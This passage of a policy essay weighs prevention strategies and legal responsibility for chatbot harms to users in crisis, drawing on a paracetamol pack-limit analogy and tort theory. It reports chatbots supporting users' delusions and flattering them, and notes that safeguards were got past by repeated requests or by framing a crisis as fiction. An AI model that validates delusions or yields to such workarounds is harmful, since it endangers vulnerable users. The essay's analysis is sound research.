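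The example also assumes that people who lose access stop using chatbots. If half the excluded users moved to an equally risky service, exclusion would prevent 6.5 cases instead of 13. If half moved to a service that was twice as risky, exclusion would prevent none.

Someone shut out of a leading chatbot could end up using a much worse one. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations between six language models and 30 invented people in growing distress, each with one version who had a delusion and another who did not. When the person was delusional, fewer than 5% of replies from GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 supported the delusion to any degree, compared with 53% to 61% of replies from three small open-weight models. The results also suggest that a better default product can work for very ill users.

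But some redesigns may help most users without helping those who are most ill. Aquilina and colleagues also told the models to assess the user's distress before each reply. This made the replies safer when the user was only distressed, but not when the distress was part of a delusion.

Suppose the redesign in the first row cuts most users' risk by 40% but the high-risk group's by only 10%. It would prevent about 10 cases, fewer than exclusion would. If the high-risk group's yearly risk were 1 in 100, the redesign would prevent about 28 cases, compared with 121 for exclusion. The average improvement across all users can therefore be misleading, so operators should test a redesign separately on conversations with people who are delusional or suicidal.

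### Smaller packs of painkillers

Britain has tried a population strategy against suicide. In September 1998 it limited how much paracetamol (acetaminophen), a common painkiller, shops and pharmacies could sell in one pack. Interviews with hospital patients had suggested that many overdoses were impulsive. The law applied to every customer, so shops did not have to work out who was at risk.

*A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research* (Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith, 2013) compared deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales with the number expected from the earlier trend. It estimated 765 fewer deaths over about 11 years, a fall of 43%. The estimated fall was 36% under the more cautious assumption that deaths would not have risen without the law.

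Other changes could explain part of the fall. Deaths from poisoning with other drugs also declined, by 25%, although without the sudden drop that followed the law. Adjusting for that decline made little difference to the estimate. But the sudden drop disappeared when Gunnell and colleagues moved the starting point back to January 1998, when manufacturers began to change their packs.

However, an earlier study by Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, found little evidence that the law had reduced deaths. The death rate from paracetamol poisoning fell from 8.8 per million in 1997 to 5.3 in 2004, but deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants followed a similar pattern.

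Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, replied that these were poor comparisons because the law had also limited packs of aspirin, and doctors had begun to prescribe antidepressants that were less dangerous in an overdose. Gunnell later co-wrote the favourable 2013 evaluation, so the reply and the evaluation are not independent. But the figures from Morgan and colleagues partly support the reply. Suicides by methods other than drugs did not drop suddenly as those by paracetamol did, so a general decline in suicide cannot easily explain the paracetamol drop.

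Buckley and Gunnell thought the effect was real but much smaller than the government had hoped, partly because shops and customers did not follow the rules closely. In one London study, 46% of overdose patients had bought more than the law and the voluntary sales limits were meant to allow. Two studies in Scotland found no effect.

*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), the newest overview, covers 20 systematic reviews. It reports that pack limits reduced hospital admissions for self-poisoning but had mixed effects on deaths. The law probably saved lives, but how many is uncertain even with many years of national death records. Researchers have no comparable records for chatbots, so the effect of a redesign would be even harder to measure.

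The overview also gives some evidence that restricting one method leads some people to use another. After 13 countries made household gas less poisonous, suicides involving gas fell, but suicides by other methods rose in eight of those countries. Gunnell and colleagues could not measure how many people switched methods after the paracetamol law, though total suicides fell over the period.

In *Paracetamol*, a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Preet Kaur Gill (2026) explained that Britain's medicines regulator decided against smaller packs in 2024 because customers can buy more than one at a time. The regulator is now exploring legal action against excessive sales. Daily time limits on a single company's chatbots have a similar gap, because users can switch to another company's.

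The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because a smaller pack barely inconveniences someone with a headache, whereas a redesigned companion chatbot may lose qualities its users value. Pack limits also do little for people who remain at risk. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, a study of Australian hospital patients, supports smaller packs as a way to limit impulsive overdoses but considers them unlikely to prevent repeated ones. It recommends aftercare for patients who have already harmed themselves.

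### Safe defaults with extra steps in a crisis

Lawmakers can combine the two strategies, as the Australian recommendation does. Rose thought they rarely compete, although he gave priority to removing causes that affect everyone. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* also recommends balancing them.

A mixed policy for chatbots would set safe defaults for all users and add steps, such as pausing roleplay or memory, when someone shows signs of crisis.

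Suppose the operator in the worked example first cuts everyone's risk by 40%, then uses the same imperfect screening to give flagged users extra protection that halves their remaining risk. Together the two measures prevent about 20 cases if the high-risk group's risk is 1 in 1,000, and about 124 if it is 1 in 100. In both situations this prevents more cases than either exclusion or redesign alone, and nobody loses access. However, the advantage over exclusion is small when risk is concentrated, and it would disappear if the extra protection cut the remaining risk by much less than half.

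A mild step does little harm to a wrongly flagged user, so an operator can set a low threshold for mild steps and a high one for severe steps. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) recommends stricter defaults and reliable escalation for vulnerable users, but says those users should keep meaningful control.

Tests on simulated users give some support to adding such steps. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations with simulated teenagers, with and without instructions written for that age group. The instructions reduced but did not eliminate safety failures. Without the instructions, failures in handling diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the simulated teenager pushed back against an answer.

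Extra safety steps may work worst in the models where they are most needed. In simulations by Aquilina and colleagues, models were less likely to support delusions when told to check for them and plan a suitable response. But the models that behaved worst without this instruction were also unreliable at recognising delusions, so an operator can't make up for a poor underlying model by adding a crisis detector.

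Another reason to put safe defaults first is that they apply from the first message. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that crisis detection often acts after a chatbot has deepened a user's reliance or reinforced a one-sided view of events.

A mixed policy can still shift towards the high-risk strategy over time. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* describes how money and political attention tend to go to the people who seem most likely to benefit. An operator can point to a teenager whom a crisis alert helped, but it can't name the users who stayed well because their chatbot flattered them less. *Engagement-Optimized Care* proposes that companies report warning signs from before a crisis, along with missed cases, false alarms and the time taken to reach human help. Those reports would let regulators see if an operator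 had improved its crisis alerts but neglected its chatbot's default behaviour.

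## Who should bear responsibility

Arguments about blame tend to mix up three questions: who caused the harm, who should prevent future harm, and who should pay for the harm already done. Operators are responsible for safe defaults, but parents, doctors and friends can also be involved in extra steps during a crisis, and someone has to pay for the injuries that still occur.

### Three questions with different answers

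In 2003, a court in Venice held Italy's education ministry liable for severe injuries to a girl who fell against a glass wall during a gym class. According to Pardolesi and Tassone in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, the judge reasoned that the girl's fall was part of the cause, but that the school could have prevented the injury with unbreakable glass, which it installed only afterwards. The judge expected the ministry's costs to be spread among everyone who used the service or bought insurance. The judge also thought it inefficient for the girl to protect herself by giving up gym, a precaution similar to keeping people off a chatbot.

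Almost every harm has several causes. In law, a "but-for" cause is anything without which the harm would not have happened. Carro and Lagnado (2026) point out in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* that an account of Sewell Setzer's and Adam Raine's deaths could also consider parental oversight and the authorities that protect minors.

Carro and Lagnado gave 50 participants an invented case in which a user told an AI to make money and the AI decided to hack bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 out of 100 and the user's at 42. Another group, given a version in which the user ordered the hacking, rated the AI at 62 and the user at 82. When the story included the developer, participants considered the developer highly causal and attributed less to the user. People might judge a suicide differently from a theft, but a user's share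 of the blame seems to depend partly on who else is in the story.

Some people blame the chatbot itself. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) showed participants examples of manipulative chatbot behaviour. In an example of opaque reasoning, 13 participants held the model responsible, 11 the company and two the user. That may be a reasonable view of the cause, but a chatbot has no money and no legal duties, so it cannot be the answer to the other two questions.

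Blaming the chatbot can cost a victim money. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. After learning that an AI cannot legally bear fault, they moved its share to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of those judgments, depending on how the researchers counted.

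Suppose jurors assign 40% of the fault to a chatbot, 35% to the company and 25% to an injured user, and value the injury at $1 million. If the chatbot's whole share passes to the company, the user receives $750,000. If 25 of the chatbot's 40 percentage points pass to the user instead, the user is half at fault and would still receive $500,000 in California, but nothing in some other states.

### Five grounds for responsibility

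A party may deserve responsibility because it controls the hazard, knows about it, profits from it, can prevent it at the lowest cost, or has agreed to accept the risk.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the argument from cost in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He wanted to minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them, so he proposed putting liability on the "cheapest cost avoider". Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed that courts ask who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. A judge would not have to decide whether anyone should have avoided the accident.

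Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot contributes to 20 deaths a year among a million teenage users. Parents could prevent 15 of them by spending an hour a week reading their children's chats. If their time is worth $15 an hour, this would cost $780 million a year, or $52 million per death prevented. A $5 million redesign that prevents ten deaths would cost $500,000 per death prevented. The operator is therefore the cheapest cost avoider, even though parents would prevent more deaths.

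Parents would still have a useful role. If linking their accounts to their children's takes five minutes, it costs $1.25 million in total. If the resulting alerts prevent two of the ten remaining deaths, that is $625,000 per death prevented. Calabresi's principle points most clearly to one party when that party's precautions make everyone else's unnecessary, but an alert works only if an operator sends it and a parent responds.

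The table applies the five grounds to six parties:

| | Control | Knowledge | Profit | Cost of prevention | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Choose what to write and when to stop, unless illness impairs this | Know their own lives, but not how the model will behave | None | Low when well, high in a crisis | Adults can accept risks they understand |
| Parents | Can set limits on a child's device | Know the child, but rarely the conversations | None | Low for settings, high for supervision | Can agree for a child, within limits |
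| Clinicians | Little, except through a care plan | Know the illness, and the chatbot use if they ask | None from the chatbot | A few questions per patient | Can advise, but not agree for a capable adult |
| Operators | Choose the model, memory and safeguards | Have the conversations and test results | Subscriptions and other revenue | Low per user, because one change reaches everyone | Choose to offer the product |
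| App stores | Decide which apps to list | May know the user's age range, but not the conversations | Commission on many subscriptions | Low for age signals and ratings | Choose to distribute the product |
| The state | Can bind every company at once | Can demand company records | None directly | Low per user, but slow | Cannot accept the risk for adults |

Clinicians cannot be responsible for people who have never been patients, but with little effort they can help those already in their care. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend that clinicians routinely ask patients with new psychosis about chatbots. They should ask what the patient uses a chatbot for, how far they trust it, and whether heavy use coincides with insomnia, intoxication or stress. Clinicians can also teach families the early warning signs.

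App stores are well placed to pass on a user's age range and display an honest age rating, but they cannot see or correct a chatbot's replies. The rating also depends on what the operator tells the store. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states suing OpenAI present the 12+ and 13+ ratings the company claimed for its app as part of a false appearance of safety. A store that had reason to doubt a rating would share some responsibility for displaying it, but not for how people use the chatbot in a browser.

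The state is most useful where competition discourages companies from being cautious. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred to return to a flattering chatbot, so a company that reduces flattery may lose customers to one that doesn't. A rule that applies to all companies removes much of that disadvantage.

### The argument for operators

The case for putting most of the burden on operators has five premises:

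1. They choose the design, including how to train the model and whether to give it a memory.
2. They can see the conversations.
3. They can change millions of conversations at once.
4. They earn money when people use the product.
5. Whoever creates a risk, can observe it, can reduce it cheaply and benefits from it should do most to prevent it.

*AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of complaints about Replika, puts responsibility "squarely on the developers". An operator could object that it doesn't design the replies because nobody at the company writes them, but the study rejects this excuse. That seems right for recurring behaviour, which a company can measure and train against. It is less fair for a strange reply that appears once in a billion conversations.

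Good evidence supports the claim that operators can change millions of conversations at once. In the tests of social behaviour by Huang and colleagues, the lowest failure rate roughly halved between April and September 2026. No family could achieve a similar reduction by being careful. But Anthropic's Claude Opus models hardly improved between February and September, so progress isn't automatic.

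The argument is stronger for companion apps than for general assistants because of how companion apps make money. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, argue that companion companies sell continuity, because users must keep paying to preserve the relationship as it was. They interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions and concluded that responsibility "runs inversely to control". Companies could change a companion overnight, while users dealt with the grief and tried to limit their own dependence.

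Operators can answer that they see only what people type. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets an adult name someone for OpenAI to alert. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, trained staff review the situation and may send that person a short message. According to mHealthSpot's *ChatGPT introduces Trusted Contact feature to alert loved ones about self-harm discussions*, OpenAI aims to do this within an hour but accepts that an alert may not reflect the user's exact situation. The staff cannot tell from the chat whether the user is alone or telling the truth.

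The company could learn more only by reading more private conversations or contacting people without permission. OpenAI deliberately limits what the alert reveals, and the trusted contact has to accept the role first. Intervention can also hurt users. One of Eom and colleagues' interviewees said they felt "stigmatized just for having a feeling" when ChatGPT switched to a safety response.

This objection is strong against making operators responsible for finding every person in danger, but much weaker against making them responsible for a chatbot's ordinary behaviour. For example, OpenAI does not need to know anything about a user to stop ChatGPT from agreeing that his mother is spying on him.

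Adults also have a right to take risks. The companion users generally accepted intervention over suicide, but one opposed guardrails that "basically neuter the personality of the AI". Eom and colleagues recruited them from Reddit groups devoted to AI companions, so the sample probably missed people who had quit after serious harm. Even so, someone who understands the danger has a reasonable claim to keep a flattering companion they enjoy.

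That claim depends on the user knowing the risk, which is hard when the company can change the product and researchers are still working out what it does. The claim also covers only the user's own safety. *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) proposes judging liability by comparing the risks the parties impose on each other. Two drivers put each other in similar danger, but Suzanne Adams did not use ChatGPT and posed no comparable risk to OpenAI. If ChatGPT contributed to her death, Fletcher's approach would give her estate a stronger claim than most users have, even if preventing the death would have been expensive.

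### The argument for users and families

The opposite argument also rests on control and knowledge:

1. Users decide what to write and when to stop.
2. They know facts that they can hide from the operator, such as their age, medical history and plans.
3. Adults who want the freedom to take a risk should accept the consequences.
4. Parents have the authority to decide what their children use, and know how mature each child is.

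*Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) accepts that companies owe a duty of care, but puts the main responsibility for the remaining risks on users. It compares chatbots to McDonald's coffee, which is hot because customers order it hot. This comparison helps companies less than it seems to, because in the 1994 case of a woman who spilled McDonald's coffee on herself, the jury put 80% of the fault on the company and 20% on her.

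OpenAI's misuse defence in the Raine case rests on the same argument. Its court filing, quoted by Tangermann in *OpenAI Says Boy’s Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong*, attributes the harm partly or wholly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". An adult who ignores a clear and specific warning bears some responsibility. But Adam was 16, and dependence, mania and suicidal despair can take away a person's ability to stop.

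ITIF relies on the premise about parents when it objects to the GUARD Act on the ground that bans displace them. Such a ban would overrule a parent who believes, perhaps correctly, that a companion chatbot helps a shy 16-year-old practise conversation.

The usual objection to holding parents responsible is that they cannot supervise conversations they don't know about. Lawyers for Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, blame his philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. A police investigation found no family or emotional cause, according to Tech Justice Law. No court has tested these allegations, but if they are true, even attentive parents might have seen nothing to worry them.

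Parents who read their teenager's chats may misjudge them. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), parents tended to rate an interaction as high risk once one alarming subject came up, while child psychology experts paid more attention to how often such interactions happened and how long they lasted. A parent might therefore panic about a single dark remark, or miss a dependence that has grown through hundreds of harmless-looking messages. A teenager who knows that a parent is constantly reading the chats may also move to another chatbot or stop confiding in anyone.

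ITIF's own proposals partly resolve the disagreement. It wants better parental controls and more openness about the kinds of conversations companion chatbots have with children, and only operators can provide these. Parents can fairly be responsible for choosing the settings and responding to alerts, but the company should remain responsible for the chatbot's replies because it can change them.

### Four hard cases

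#### A teenager who lies about her age

A 14-year-old girl tells a chatbot that she is 30. She lies deliberately, but her lie isn't valid consent, because age limits exist to protect children whose judgement is still immature. The chatbot's operator should expect such lies. The Florida Attorney General alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in Florida are under 13.

If a child's phone identifies her as an adult, the operator may have done all it reasonably could to establish her age if she writes nothing that suggests otherwise, but not if she asks for help with eighth-grade homework every evening. A parent who entered a false birth year on the phone also bears some responsibility, since entering the right one would have been just as easy. A chatbot with safe defaults for adults would protect her to some extent even if every age check failed.

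#### An adult with no history of illness

Olisaeloka and colleagues describe an Ontario man who used ChatGPT for his son's assignment and, over three weeks, became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. He became paranoid and stopped sleeping properly, although he had no previous psychiatric diagnosis.

He had no diagnosis to disclose and no reason to consult a clinician beforehand, and he could hardly have agreed to a risk he didn't know about. His family might have noticed the insomnia, but only the operator could both observe the conversation and change the replies. Control, knowledge and cost are therefore all reasons to make the operator responsible for prevention.

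Deciding when operators should pay compensation is hard, because a user who became delusional might have become ill anyway. If operators had to pay in every such case, they would pay for many illnesses they did not cause. But many people whom a chatbot had harmed would get nothing if they had to prove that it caused their illness.

#### A real crisis presented as fiction

OpenAI's lawyers say Adam Raine repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past ChatGPT's safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. His family disputes the company's account. OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check either account against them.

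When a user presents a real crisis as a story, the user knows it is real but the operator does not, and treating every dark story as an emergency would make the chatbot useless to novelists. But the chatbot can often respond safely without deciding whether the story is true. It can help the user describe a character's grief, ask how the user is feeling, and withhold practical information about suicide, which is just as dangerous when it appears in a story.

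Operators can also foresee that people will try to get around a refusal. One of the companion users told Eom and colleagues that some services refused a request at first but gave in after about five attempts, and doubted that the developers were unaware of this. The more easily a safeguard fails, the less sense it makes to blame the person who got past it. Blame is especially hard to justify if that person was a suicidal teenager, because people in such a crisis often hide their suicidal thoughts.

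#### A model running at home

Some people run an open-weight model on their own computer, as two of Eom and colleagues' 20 interviewees did to protect their privacy. In that case, there is no operator, and the developer cannot see the conversations or correct copies already downloaded.

The case for holding users responsible is clearest when a healthy adult who understands the risks uses an open-weight model, because that person controls the model and has gone to some trouble to get it. A 14-year-old or someone in a manic episode has not consented in the same way, but nobody else is well placed to protect them. The developer can act only before release. It should still build in safeguards then, since the open-weight models in Huang and colleagues' tests did badly, but a skilled user can retrain a model to remove them.

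Websites that host the models and companies that make software for running them could supply safer default settings. Relatives and clinicians also matter more when people run a model themselves than when they use ChatGPT, because no company is watching for signs of a crisis. If someone is injured, there may be nobody who can fairly be made to pay.

### Where the grounds agree and where they conflict

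For a commercial chatbot's ordinary behaviour, the grounds for assigning responsibility mostly point to the operator. The operator controls the chatbot, can test it, earns money from it and can change it easily, and few users have knowingly agreed to have a delusion confirmed. The grounds conflict over detecting individual crises, because an operator can prevent more harm by reading more of users' conversations, but users may not have agreed to this. They also conflict over features such as romance and memory, because the easiest way to prevent harm may be to remove something that many adults have knowingly chosen.

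The sharpest conflict is over who pays for injuries. Calabresi's principle does not require precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent, so some people will be injured even if every company behaves efficiently. Leaving them to bear the loss would be unfair, since everyone else benefits from the cheaper product. Calabresi therefore wanted to spread such losses through insurance or prices.

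Coleman (2005), in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, explains how a state could completely separate preventing harm from compensating victims. It could fine companies for taking unreasonable risks, whether or not anyone was hurt, and compensate victims from a common fund. An annual levy of 12.5 cents on each of 800 million users would raise $100 million each year. The fund could also help people injured by a model with no operator, but it would still need a rule for deciding whose illness counted as a chatbot injury.

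Coleman once defended this kind of separation but came to regret it. He now argues that it treats an injury as a cost to distribute and overlooks the wrong that one party has done to another. On his later view, a company that failed in its duty of care must itself repair the harm. Mathias Habib's father asked of OpenAI, "So what is the purpose of engaging with children?" Payment from a fund would not oblige the company to answer him. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by letting the fund pay families quickly and then sue any company that had failed to take reasonable care.
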